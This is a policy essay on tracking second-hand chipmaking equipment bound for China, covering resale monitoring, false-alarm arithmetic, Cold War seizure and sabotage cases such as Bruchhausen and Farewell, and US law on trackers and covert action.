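Chinese auctions were still selling old ASML lithography machines in October 2025, according to listings Reuters found on Alibaba Auction. The listings do not show that anyone broke the law. ASML has legally sold China several hundred DUV machines, and their owners may well be free to resell them to other Chinese companies. Reuters did not report any Nikon or Canon equipment in these auctions. Its sources mentioned parts from those companies only in connection with the Shenzhen prototype.

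Chinese fabs have also used second-hand parts to improve machines they already own. According to Fudzilla, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that fabs making advanced phone and AI chips had fitted ASML's immersion machines with better wafer stages, lenses and sensors from the second-hand market. The wafer stage is the table that moves the wafer under the lens. A better stage and better sensors reduce misalignment between repeated exposures, so the fab ruins fewer chips.

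American and Dutch rules limit the upgrades and servicing that ASML may provide to these fabs. The second-hand parts partly make up for this, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. In December 2024, BIS tried to prevent such upgrades by restricting software that would adapt DUV machines for multiple exposures. A physical part that left ASML years ago is much harder to restrict. Location reporting would not detect the upgrade either, because the machine does not move.

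Foreign parts have turned up in Chinese-built machines too. The most advanced lithography machine from a Huawei-financed group of companies uses Zeiss projection lenses, according to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that is true, the lenses may well have come from ASML's machines or its stock of spares, though someone could also have stolen them from Zeiss.

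An agency that cannot watch everything should probably prioritize immersion parts over EUV parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, or about 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. They argue that an engineer can learn how a component works by dismantling it, but not how to stop its heat and vibration from disturbing the others. Putting a better stage in a working immersion machine can improve production much sooner than studying EUV parts would. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) similarly argues that China's access to older lithography equipment is a greater threat than the prototype.

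### The South Korean resale halt

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, used to sell old machines through brokers, and people in the trade believed many went to China. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that both companies had stopped these sales. Three traders said the companies had been storing used machines in warehouses since 2022, according to Mobile World Live. One source said the companies feared trouble with the US government if the machines reached China. Another said some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia. Samsung said only that it followed American export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*.

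The companies wanted the United States to let them keep equipping their own fabs in China without a separate licence for each shipment, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Mulls to Offload Outdated NAND Equipment in China* (2024). Rather than risk that permission, they apparently held back even machines that they could have sold legally, such as old etching machines.

This restraint was expensive and did not last. By November 2024 Samsung had weak results and a growing stock of unsold machines, and was reportedly planning to sell old equipment from its Xi'an fab through Chinese companies or other intermediaries. In August 2025 the United States revoked the standing permissions anyway, according to Reuters' *US Puts Up Barriers to Korean Chipmakers Manufacturing in China* (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix have therefore lost much of what they were trying to protect, though they still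 have a reason to be careful because they now need licences to equip their Chinese fabs.

In spring 2026 Samsung reportedly invited bids for about 123 idle machines, 86 in Xi'an and 37 in South Korea. Most were for processes of 65 to 90 nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Selling 100+ Tools from Xi'an and Korea* (2026). Selling these older machines does little to weaken export controls. The Xi'an fab has also stopped making 128-layer memory chips, and 128 layers is the threshold at which American restrictions on such equipment begin. Any machines left over from that line would be more sensitive than those in the reported sale.

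The AI boom has made used machines scarce. Toolmakers are negotiating contracts three years before delivery, one to two years earlier than usual, according to 권 (2026) in *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다*. 김 (2026) reported in *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* that Samsung and SK Hynix increasingly reuse old machines for simpler chips or for packaging. Chinese fabs, which had relied on used machines in place of foreign equipment they could not buy new, now compete for them with new fabs in India and Vietnam.

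This shortage may have kept more equipment out of China than the voluntary halt did. It also makes diversion more profitable, because a Chinese buyer with state money can outbid most others. It gives Chinese toolmakers an opportunity, since a fab that cannot find a used foreign machine is more willing to try a Chinese one. A successful monitoring system would give them the same opportunity.

### How a monitoring system would work

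The system would need a register of machines, with the serial number, model, owner and location of each. Toolmakers already have most of this information for machines they still service, but they may know only the first buyer of the others. Governments could collect the missing information by requiring owners to report every sale, as most countries do for cars. The register should also include the most important modules, such as lenses and wafer stages, because a buyer may want only those.

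Analysts would then look for the same machines in advertisements. Namdar and Saénz collected 7,927 listings from nine websites, covering 2010 to March 2024. About two thirds were on one site, Fabsurplus. Only 177 were for lithography equipment, and 135 of those came from one dealer, CSI Semi. A small team could therefore watch most of the publicly advertised lithography machines, but it would often not know where they were, because only 36 of the 177 listings gave a location.

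Matching a listing to the register would also take work. Manufacturers sometimes give identical items different product numbers, and descriptions change as a machine passes from one trader to the next. If a listing has no serial number, an analyst has to ask the seller for it. Many of the best machines never appear on a website because the broker already knows who wants them.

A listing for a used machine usually doesn't show where the machine will go, because the seller hasn't found a buyer yet. The important check comes when a buyer appears, and often only the broker and the bank know who that is. They can ask who owns the buyer, what its address is and in which fab it will install the machine. Company registries can confirm some of the answers, but Chinese buyers sometimes disguise the purchasing company, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

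Simple warning signs, such as a buyer having no production line, can mislead. Namdar and Saénz found that the main customers for used equipment are research and educational institutions. Large chipmakers rarely buy it for production because they would have to redesign their processes around it. An honest university laboratory and a front for the Shenzhen project might therefore send a broker much the same enquiry.

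Customs agencies hold further evidence in export declarations, which name the sender, the recipient and the goods. Past declarations also show what else the buyer has imported. If a company in Malaysia has bought three lithography machines but has no fab, officials should ask where the machines are. South Korean customs can see a machine leave for Malaysia but must rely on Malaysian customs to see whether it is re-exported. Smugglers can also lie about the contents of a shipment, as they did with the AI servers that Malaysia intercepted.

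Freight companies can provide practical information about where a machine is going. A lithography machine needs specialists to disconnect and pack it, vehicles that protect it from shocks, and often space on a cargo aircraft. The packing company knows the weight and number of crates, and the haulier knows the real delivery address. It is easier for a buyer to invent an end use than to hide these details from the companies moving the machine. Spare parts are much harder to trace because an ordinary courier can deliver them.

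If the evidence still points to diversion, officials can ask the seller to wait, demand a licence application or have customs inspect the crates. An inspector would compare the serial numbers with the register and check that no module was missing. Whether a government may block the sale depends on where the machine is and whose rules cover it. The toolmaker can also refuse to install or service the machine, which makes it less useful without anyone having to seize it.

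No single organisation has all these records now. Toolmakers have records of the machines, brokers of the buyers, and freight companies of the destinations. They are also reluctant to share them. Namdar and Saénz describe general mistrust in the trade, and large companies worry that competitors could obtain sensitive components. Fabs would not want rivals to learn how many machines they have, either. Governments could let officials look up individual serial numbers without publishing the whole register.

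### False alarms

A monitoring system can be quite accurate and still flag mostly innocent sales, because innocent sales are far more common. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 listings, or 1 percent, lead to illegal sales to forbidden users, and the other 4,950 lead to legal ones. An automatic screen that catches 80 percent of the illegal sales and wrongly flags 5 percent of the legal ones would flag 40 illegal sales and about 248 legal ones.

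The share of flags that are right is:

P = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

p is the share of sales that are illegal, s is the share of illegal sales that the screen catches, and f is the share of legal sales that it wrongly flags. With these numbers, the screen catches 40 illegal sales but also flags about 248 legal ones, so P, the share of flagged sales that are illegal, is about 14 percent.

An investigator now checks each of the 288 flagged sales by asking the toolmaker about the serial number, finding out who owns the buyer and calling the freight company. Suppose this second check identifies 90 percent of the illegal sales and clears 90 percent of the legal ones.

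| | Illegal sales | Legal sales | Share that are illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listings | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 40 | about 248 | 14% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 36 | about 25 | 59% |

More than half of the remaining flags are right, which is enough to justify an inspection. But the system has missed 14 of the 50 illegal sales, including four that the second check wrongly cleared. It would do worse if both checks relied on the same forged documents, so the second check should use evidence that the buyer does not control, such as the toolmaker's records.

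Even with the first result, three people could investigate all 288 flags in less than a year if each flag took two working days. The false alarms would do serious harm only if officials blocked every flagged sale before investigating it. They would then stop 248 legal sales, and brokers would soon stop cooperating.

The result depends heavily on how common illegal sales are, which nobody knows. If only 0.1 percent of the machines were headed for a forbidden user, the same screen would produce about 254 flags, of which only four, or fewer than 2 percent, would be right. Limiting the search to sensitive equipment helps much more than slightly improving the algorithm. Namdar and Saénz's 177 listings for lithography machines are few enough that investigators could skip the screen and call every seller.

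### Secret monitoring and open alternatives

The secrecy Brunel wants has some advantages. An investigator posing as a broker may hear a buyer explain what the false paperwork is for, which no buyer would tell a regulator. Smugglers also cannot easily adapt to checks they don't know about.

An agency working in secret cannot require anyone to report a sale, and it would have trouble using a toolmaker's records without the company's help. It can see public listings and what its informants tell it. It may also be reluctant to block a sale, since that could reveal how the agency learned of it. Most owners of lithography machines are large companies that would obey a clear rule, so governments can learn more by asking them openly.

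The mildest open measure is resale consent, which would require owners to get approval from the toolmaker or a government before selling a machine. Governments could make it a condition of an export licence, or toolmakers could put it in the sales contract. DMG Mori already has something similar for machine tools that may lock after being moved. The requirement would work best for new machines, because it is hard to add a condition to a completed sale.

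Fabs would object that a consent requirement makes their machines harder to sell and therefore less valuable. This objection is reasonable, particularly if the toolmaker makes the decision. Used machines compete with new ones, so a toolmaker with a veto could block a safe sale to protect its own business. A government should make the final decision, within a fixed time.

Buy-back goes further, because the toolmaker itself buys the machine and chooses the next owner. The toolmaker already has the engineers and spare parts to refurbish equipment. If ASML bought back 30 immersion machines a year at €20 million each (both figures are invented), it would spend €600 million, about 2 percent of its annual sales, and could recover much of that by reselling the machines to approved customers. The South Korean halt shows why such an offer is necessary. Samsung and SK Hynix could store their old machines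 for a time, but storage costs money, and a company with poor results will eventually want to sell.

A buy-back offer has to compete with other bids. If a front company will pay €35 million for a machine, an offer of €20 million will attract only owners who care about the rules or about their relationship with ASML. Buy-back therefore works better with resale consent, which can stop the owner from accepting the higher bid.

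Some equipment is worth more to an adversary than to any legitimate buyer. An EUV mirror too worn for production may be nearly worthless to a fab but may still teach the Shenzhen team a great deal. Certified destruction makes the most sense for such parts. A witness records the serial number, watches the part being destroyed and reports it to the register. A certificate from the scrap dealer alone would not be enough, because the dealer could sell the part and still certify its destruction.

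In 2007 the Pentagon began shredding retired F-14 fighters because Iran, the only other country that flew them, was trying to get parts from American military surplus. The Pentagon owned those aircraft, but a private fab would expect compensation for destroying anything that still had a market value. Destroying working immersion machines would also be wasteful while other chipmakers are waiting years for new ones.

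As a last resort, a government can buy the equipment itself. In 1997 the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova after learning that Iran was interested in them. A government might do the same with an immersion machine at a bankruptcy auction, where the seller has to take the highest bid and the toolmaker may not want the machine. It could then resell the machine to an approved buyer. But the government could not afford to buy up the whole market, and if it bought too predictably, sellers would invent Chinese bidders to raise the price.

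Open measures would also make secret monitoring easier. If honest owners report their sales, a machine that disappears from the register attracts attention, and investigators can concentrate on the few brokers whose machines repeatedly go missing.

### The sales that are hardest to reach

Spare parts would overwhelm a monitoring system designed for whole machines. If the screen from the invented example checked the 60,000 parts on SurplusGLOBAL's marketplace, it would produce 3,450 flags, 2,970 of them false. Spending two days investigating each flag would occupy about 31 people for a year, for just one website. The only practical approach is to ignore nearly all parts and watch a few kinds, such as projection lenses, wafer stages, alignment sensors and EUV mirrors. Even then, a seller who does not know what a part is for may list it under the wrong name.

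The American Enterprise Institute report recommends controlling whole machines first and vital components later, because assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying one. That is sensible advice for keeping a Chinese fab from getting a new machine, but it helps less with upgrades, where the fab already has a working machine and needs only a better stage.

Older models are hard to monitor because governments have often chosen not to control them. If a machine does not need a licence, customs has little reason to stop it, and its sale to a Chinese fab may not be diversion. But better parts can make the same machine more capable. The American Enterprise Institute therefore wants the rules to be based on measurable properties, including aperture and alignment accuracy, rather than on the kind of chip the buyer says it will make. Regulators would have to consider what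 a machine could do after an upgrade, since it might be below the limit when sold. The register is also least complete for old machines, which may have had several owners and no contact with their maker for years.

Sales inside China are the hardest to monitor or stop. The machine crosses no border, so foreign customs agencies don't see it, and the broker, the freight company and the buyer are all subject to Chinese law. BIS can inspect a site in China only with the consent of the Chinese commerce ministry. Even private ownership checks can be dangerous. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five employees. Foreign analysts can still read public auction listings, which may show what is being sold, but they can rarely stop a sale.

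American officials have more influence when the seller is a foreign company. Samsung needs American licences to keep equipping its Xi'an fab, so BIS could require it to report the serial number and buyer of every machine it sells there. That requirement would have covered the 86 machines in Xi'an that Samsung reportedly offered in 2026, but not what the buyers did with them afterwards.

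## Intercepting, substituting and corrupting what the buyer obtains

Once investigators know that a machine or part is on its way to a forbidden fab, they can seize it, or let the delivery go ahead with something worthless in the crate or a part that will fail later. Brunel proposes corrupting the ASML trade secrets that China already has. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from the Cold War, when American agencies seized, swapped and sabotaged goods bound for the Soviet Union, which also wanted Western chipmaking equipment.

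### The Bruchhausen network

In October 1974 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German living in Los Angeles, set up four companies in southern California, and later added eight more. His agents bought controlled electronics, assured the makers that the goods would stay in the United States, and sent them to West Germany. Most then went through Switzerland or Austria to the Soviet bloc. Between 1977 and 1980 the network made more than 300 shipments without proper licences, according to records collected in *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*. On customs forms, the agents falsely declared a computerised drafting system, ordered for $90,360, as "meters" worth about $14,000.

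Lara Baker, a computing specialist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, studied the invoices for the prosecution. His testimony appears in the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982). Baker concluded that the Soviets had bought at least one complete, medium-sized chip factory, including saws for silicon crystals, equipment for making masks, testers, and machines for wiring and packaging the finished chips. They knew what they wanted down to the model number. They also bought in a sensible order, starting with production equipment and buying mainly test equipment a year later.

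The prosecutor at Bruchhausen's trial said the factory had raised the Soviets' share of good chips from 10 percent to 70 or 80 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West German ‘Techno Bandit’ Did ‘Tremendous Harm,’ Prosecutor Says*. He had an interest in making the harm sound serious, so the figure may be too high. Time reported that two car-sized lithography machines, made by Perkin-Elmer and priced at $250,000 each, disappeared in a case involving Switzerland. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was the suspected beneficiary.

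American officials could have stopped the network earlier. The US consulate in Düsseldorf received two anonymous letters about it in 1977 and 1978, but the Commerce Department did little with them and failed to connect them with warnings from two manufacturers. One of them, Fairchild, asked the FBI and military intelligence about Bruchhausen's manager in California, Anatoli Maluta, and reported that neither saw any reason to refuse him. The Soviets already had their factory when a Commerce agent took the evidence to a federal prosecutor in 1980 and about 15 customs agents joined the case.

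A court convicted Maluta and his assistant in 1981. British authorities caught Bruchhausen in 1985, and two years later an American judge sentenced him to 15 years for wire fraud, as the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported. In 1992 an appeals court reversed the wire fraud convictions. The judges reasoned that the manufacturers had received the full price and had no property right in where their products went afterwards.

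### Operation Exodus

In 1981 the Commerce Department had five or six export inspectors for the country, five of them at one New York airport. They looked at about 230,000 of the roughly nine million export declarations filed that year, or less than 3 percent. They had no power to seize anything and had to call in the Customs Service.

The Customs Service began Operation Exodus in late 1981, assigning inspectors and investigators to look for unlicensed technology on its way to the Soviet bloc. They made thousands of seizures over the following years, although exporters complained that the inspections held up many lawful shipments. The best-known success came in November 1983, when West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer that had travelled through South Africa. The dealer behind the shipment, Richard Mueller, had been supplying the Soviets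 for years. An American consultant told the Senate subcommittee that Mueller had taken him to Moscow in 1975 to meet officials who wanted American machines for a new chip factory.

Seizure is the least demanding of these options because investigators need to know only that the goods require a licence and do not have one. If they are wrong, they can return the goods. But the buyer can order again, so the damage depends on how hard the goods are to replace. A smuggler who loses a pallet of AI servers can probably buy another, but a Chinese fab that loses a second-hand wafer stage for an immersion machine may wait a long time for the next one, especially while used equipment is scarce.

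Sometimes the buyer sends the goods back. The Soviet Union once asked an American company to upgrade a $70,000 image-processing system that the Soviets had obtained illegally through Britain. Federal agents seized the system when it arrived in California, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US*. The Shenzhen team is unlikely to send equipment back for upgrades, because it employs people who used to do such work for ASML.

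### The crate of sand

A popular story from this period, that customs officers filled a Soviet order with sand, is substantially true. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the investigators in the Bruchhausen case decided to substitute sand for one of the network's shipments to Moscow. The Commerce Department refused to pay for the crating and air freight, so the Customs Service agreed to pay. This testimony dates from 1982, soon after the events, and the witness had little reason to invent the sand, since he mentioned it only to complain about the Commerce Department's stinginess.

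Later versions are less reliable. Gus Weiss, a White House economist who worked on technology exports, wrote that officials had replaced an embargoed computer with sandbags and enclosed a note that he declined to quote. He credited the Commerce Department with discovering the order. The podcast Malicious Life dates the swap to 1982 and says it replaced parts for chipmaking machines with about 6,000 pounds of sand. These accounts may mix up two or more operations.

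Substitution avoids the main risk of sending a hidden tracker with real goods, because investigators can let the crate travel on without losing the equipment. But it works only until someone opens the crate. The smugglers' inspectors in the New Jersey chip case would have found the sand immediately.

### The Farewell operation

Sabotaged goods must pass such an inspection, so the saboteur needs to know much more about the buyer. The CIA got that knowledge from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell.

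In 1970 the Soviet leadership reorganised its technical espionage under a KGB department called Directorate T, whose officers abroad formed Line X. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) explains that Vetrov's job was to evaluate what they collected, which let him see the whole programme. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to people they had recruited. They also showed that Line X had obtained two thirds to three quarters of what Moscow had requested.

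The remainder was a list of items the Soviet Union still wanted. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that in January 1982 he proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the United States supply some of them itself. American engineers would alter the items so that they looked genuine on arrival and failed later. Casey liked the idea. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI jointly ran the operation, and American companies helped prepare the goods.

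Weiss writes that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss calls the programme a great success and says the Soviets never detected it.

Weiss's account warrants caution because he thought of the operation himself and names no factory, model or date that would let anyone check a particular failure. The CIA published his article in its own journal, which makes it likely that the programme existed but does not confirm each result. Vetrov's list of officers had a more visible effect. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's European operations collapsed.

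The FBI ran a similar scheme, Operation Intering, through an Austrian businessman who was already exporting American goods to Europe. An agent had seen him enter the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and later ran into him in a bar, according to NDTV's *Russian Spies Were Stealing Crucial US Tech During Cold War*. The Austrian sold goods worth millions of dollars to Bulgarians who were also buying for East Germany and the Soviet Union. The FBI subtly altered some of the goods and made others useless, but left some untouched to keep the buyers' trust, according to a Politico investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How America's FBI Sabotaged Tech-Stealing Spies from the USSR*. A similar operation with lithography parts might therefore have to supply a Chinese fab with some working parts.

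### The Siberian pipeline story

The most famous claim about Farewell is that it blew up a pipeline. Thomas Reed, who had worked with Weiss on Reagan's National Security Council, wrote in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that the CIA had let the Soviets steal sabotaged control software. Reed said the software drove the pumps and valves of a Siberian gas pipeline until the pipeline exploded in the summer of 1982, in a blast visible from space. William Safire repeated the story in a 2004 column that the Taipei Times also published.

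Weiss mentions only flawed turbines, not software or an explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the likely region, told The Moscow Times that the only such explosion there in 1982 happened in April and was caused by bad construction. He had an obvious motive to deny an American success, but Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studies cyberwar, also found no news reports from 1982 to support Reed. According to *the secret history of cold war* (2020), the journalist Alex French, who read several drafts of the story, also found that it became unclear on close examination.

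Also, if Casey first heard the proposal in January 1982, the CIA had only about half a year to get the software altered, stolen, installed and running a working pipeline. The explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it. Sabotaged turbines are more plausible, but they are a much weaker precedent for using corrupted code to destroy an industrial project.

### What a saboteur would need to know about China

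The CIA learned from the KGB's list which goods Moscow still lacked and would be eager to accept. Without it, American engineers could have spent months preparing a faulty version of something the Soviets already had. The FBI had less need for a list in Operation Intering because its middleman received the orders directly. In both cases, someone inside the trade could tell the Americans what the buyer wanted.

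There is no public sign that Western agencies have such a source in China's chip industry, and the CIA's past losses in China will make one harder to recruit. Such a source might also see less than Vetrov did. Soviet agencies sent their requirements to a central department, whereas SMIC, Huawei and the Chinese toolmakers can each buy through their own brokers, so someone who handled one company's orders might know nothing about the others.

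Investigators can work out for themselves some of what a buyer will want. In 1982 Baker pointed out that the Soviets would soon need spare parts for a special oven they had bought through Bruchhausen, and he suggested warning the manufacturers to expect orders from strangers. The US Energy Department had warned suppliers in this way when it expected another country to look for nuclear-related equipment. The suppliers cooperated, and nobody shipped the equipment.

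The same approach could help with chipmaking equipment. Officials already know roughly which parts the Shenzhen team and the Chinese fabs lack, so they can tell suppliers which enquiries to report and customs officers which crates to open. That is enough to seize a part, but to sabotage one, an agency would also have to know which machine it was for, how the buyer would test it and which seller the buyer trusted.

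China is also better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls, argues that the Soviet Union obtained plenty of Western technology but could not absorb it. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. People who follow a manual that literally will copy its mistakes. The study finds that Chinese companies are successfully absorbing banned technology and improving on it. Their engineers are therefore more likely to question a part or drawing that looks wrong.

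### Corrupting stolen designs

Using a cyberattack to alter stolen designs would avoid having to get a faulty part into the right crate. But the attackers would have to find the files, and altering one copy would do nothing if the engineers used another or had already built the part.

The Shenzhen engineers can also check a drawing against salvaged ASML components. If the drawing shows a bracket two millimetres thicker than the salvaged one, they will trust the salvaged part. Former ASML employees may remember the correct value or at least recognise an absurd one. Both checks are weakest for details that are hard to measure or remember, such as a long table of software settings.

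Even a fault that gets past the engineers may do little harm. A large one will show up in the first test, while routine calibration may correct a very small one. The most damaging faults would appear only after months of use, but the team may change the prototype's design before then.

If each check catches a share d of the faults, the chance that a fault survives n independent checks is:

S = (1 − d)ⁿ

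Suppose the team makes four checks and each catches half of the faults. About 6 percent of the faults would survive, so an agency that planted 20 could expect one to remain. (These numbers are invented, and real checks overlap, which would help the attacker.) The team would find the other 19 and realise that someone had tampered with its files.

Weiss argued that the operation would succeed even if exposed, because once the KGB learned that some of its goods were faulty, it would have to distrust all of them. This is the best argument for Brunel's proposal. If the Shenzhen team had 10,000 drawings and its hundred or so graduates spent two hours rechecking each one, they would finish in five weeks. At 20 hours per drawing, they would need about a year, a serious delay for a project that is supposed to produce chips by 2028. But they would understand the machine better afterwards, and the trick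 would be much less effective the second time.

The agency would probably also lose its access to the team's files. An agency that can alter these files can also read them, and might learn which parts the team lacks, who supplies them and when the next delivery is due. Vetrov's documents were valuable for the same kind of information. The agency would usually do better to keep its access secret and help customs officers stop the deliveries, though it would have to choose carefully which ones to have seized, to avoid revealing how it knew about them.

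### Faults that reach lawful customers

Sabotaged parts may not go where the agency expects. A broker who buys a faulty wafer stage for a Chinese customer may sell it instead to a fab in India or South Korea that offers more. That fab could ruin many wafers before finding the cause. Worse, some chips might pass the factory's tests and fail later in a car or a medical device.

Mistaken suspicion would cause the same harm. In the invented example of used-machine sales, 25 of the 61 sales still flagged after the second check were legal. If officials had detained all 61 machines, they could have released those 25 with an apology. If officials had sabotaged the machines instead, they would have damaged 25 lawful businesses and could not have warned the owners without exposing the operation.

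This danger was smaller in the Cold War, when the Soviet bloc had little lawful access to advanced Western electronics. China is now one of the toolmakers' largest lawful markets. If Chinese customers discovered that an American agency had doctored a machine, even those who had obeyed every rule would have good reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers instead. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea would want to know whether their own machines were safe.

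An agency would find it hard to make a convincing faulty part without the toolmaker's help. American companies gave that help in the 1980s, but Applied Materials or ASML would now risk its reputation with every fab it supplies by doing the same. Either company could more safely report a suspicious order and let customs officers seize the part.

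## What the law allows

Different laws apply to an agent who hides a tracker in Houston, a spy who recruits an engineer at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, and a technician who reads a serial number in a Chinese fab. US law can permit an operation that is a crime in the country where it takes place.

### Hidden trackers and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a judge's warrant. Whether hiding a tracker counts as a search depends largely on who owns the goods when agents install it.

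The Supreme Court first considered the question in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers had put a radio beeper in a can of chloroform with the seller's consent and followed the can to a cabin in Wisconsin. The justices found no violation, because anyone could have watched the car carry the can along public roads.

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), James Karo and two other men had ordered ether to extract cocaine from clothing. The seller, an informant, let drug agents replace one of the ten cans with their own, which contained a beeper. The U.S. Supreme Court held that installing the beeper did not infringe Karo's rights because the can was not yet his, and that selling him the can did not either, because agents learn nothing from a beeper they are not monitoring. But they did need a warrant to monitor it inside a private house, where they could not have seen the can from outside.

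The U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), because the suspect already had the property. Agents attached a satellite tracker to the underside of a Jeep that Antoine Jones was using and collected over 2,000 pages of data in 28 days. Their warrant allowed them to install the tracker only within ten days and in the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. The justices ruled that attaching the device and using it to follow the Jeep was a search, and Jones's conviction did not stand. They did not decide whether such a search could be reasonable without a warrant, because the government had raised that argument too late.

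If a toolmaker or broker lets BIS put a tracker in a crate before selling it, the case closely resembles Karo. It resembles Jones if agents secretly open a machine that a suspect already owns. A machine in transit could resemble either case, because some sales contracts transfer ownership at the loading dock and others on delivery.

A warrant avoids most of this uncertainty. It also makes the tracking data easier to use in a criminal case, according to a source in The Citizen's version of the Reuters report.

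Under the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, a magistrate judge can authorise agents to install a tracker within the judge's district and follow it anywhere. The standard warrant form, the U.S. Courts' *AO 104*, gives them up to ten days to install the device and up to 45 days to use it. That is long enough for most voyages to Asia, but agents would need a long series of extensions to track a machine that someone moves two years after delivery. Within ten days after tracking ends, agents must give a copy of the warrant to the person they tracked, unless the judge allows a delay. Without a delay, a broker would learn of the investigation while agents were still looking for his customers.

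### At the border and abroad

Customs officers can open freight leaving the country without a warrant or any suspicion. In *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018), the Fourth Circuit, an appeals court in Virginia, applied this border exception to a man who had tried to fly to Turkey with handgun parts in his luggage. The court treated the search of his bags as routine but required some individual suspicion for a month-long forensic analysis of his phone. Opening a crate of lithography parts would also be routine, but breaking the seal on a lens assembly might not be, because courts put destructive searches in the more restricted category.

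The border exception might not cover attaching a tracker to a vehicle and following it inland. In 2017, agents at Port Huron, Michigan, put one tracker on a truck arriving from Canada and another on its trailer, then followed them to Los Angeles. A federal district judge ruled in August 2018 that the exception did not cover this, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Welcome to the United States*. He reasoned that the government's interest in protecting the border weakens once the vehicle has crossed it. Both US customs agencies had policies that let agents use satellite trackers without a warrant, according to EFF, an American digital rights group that sued for the documents. The agents in the Port Huron case said they had authority to do so if they switched the device off within 48 hours, Courthouse News reported.

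The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning fits exports poorly because an exported crate leaves the United States instead of travelling further into it. The Yale Journal on Regulation also raises, but does not answer, the question closest to an export case, which is whether agents who find contraband at the border may put a tracker in its container to see where it goes. Until a court answers that question, the cautious course is to get a warrant. The 48-hour policy would be of little use anyway, since a crate bound for Shenzhen by sea would have barely left port after 48 hours.

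The US Constitution gives foreign buyers little protection once the goods are abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. But local law still applies. If American agents secretly installed a tracker in a Malaysian warehouse, Malaysia could prosecute them even if a US judge had approved the installation.

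### What BIS can order

Most of BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's enforcement section lets BIS demand records, summon witnesses, make arrests, and search or seize controlled goods. Any investigation it conducts abroad must be "consistent with applicable law".

BIS can also set up or buy a company for an undercover investigation, run it commercially and use the proceeds to cover the cost of the investigation. Its agents could therefore lawfully run a fake brokerage for used machines in the United States, which is the nearest legal equivalent to the secret market monitoring that Brunel wants. In another country, they would need that government's permission.

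BIS may already have the authority to require location reporting for chipmaking equipment, though legislators have proposed new laws to require it. The U.S. export control statute lets the government require "measures for compliance" with export controls and, as far as feasible, the identification of controlled items. A rule that every new etching machine must report its serial number and location would arguably qualify as both. A toolmaker would have trouble challenging the rule, because the statute exempts export controls from most requirements for public comment and judicial review.

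Such a rule would raise few of the problems in Jones's case, because buyers would know about the tracking before they took delivery. A secret device in every machine would be much harder to defend, because agents could not show a judge a reason to suspect each customer. If the toolmaker did not know about the device either, nobody with a right to the machine would have consented to it.

### American rules for spying and sabotage

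American law treats recruiting a purchasing clerk in Shenzhen to report deliveries as intelligence collection, but in most circumstances it treats corrupting the designs a laboratory uses as covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as influencing political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the American role, and excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Secret collection does not need the presidential approval that covert action requires, though agencies may have to notify Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

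To authorize a covert action, the president must sign a finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours, but the president cannot approve an operation that has already happened. The finding must name every agency with a significant role and state whether anyone outside the government will take part, which could include a toolmaker that helped make a faulty component.

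The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. He must also have a written plan for what to do if the operation becomes public. If the operation involved sabotaging chipmaking equipment, the plan would presumably have to cover what to tell the toolmaker's other customers.

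A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any US statute. The law does not extend this limit to foreign statutes, so a president can approve an operation that is a serious crime in the Netherlands or China.

*Executive Order 12333* (1981), which later presidents have amended, reserves covert action for the CIA in peacetime unless the president decides that another agency is more likely to succeed. The National Security Council reviews each proposal first and must give the president any dissenting opinions.

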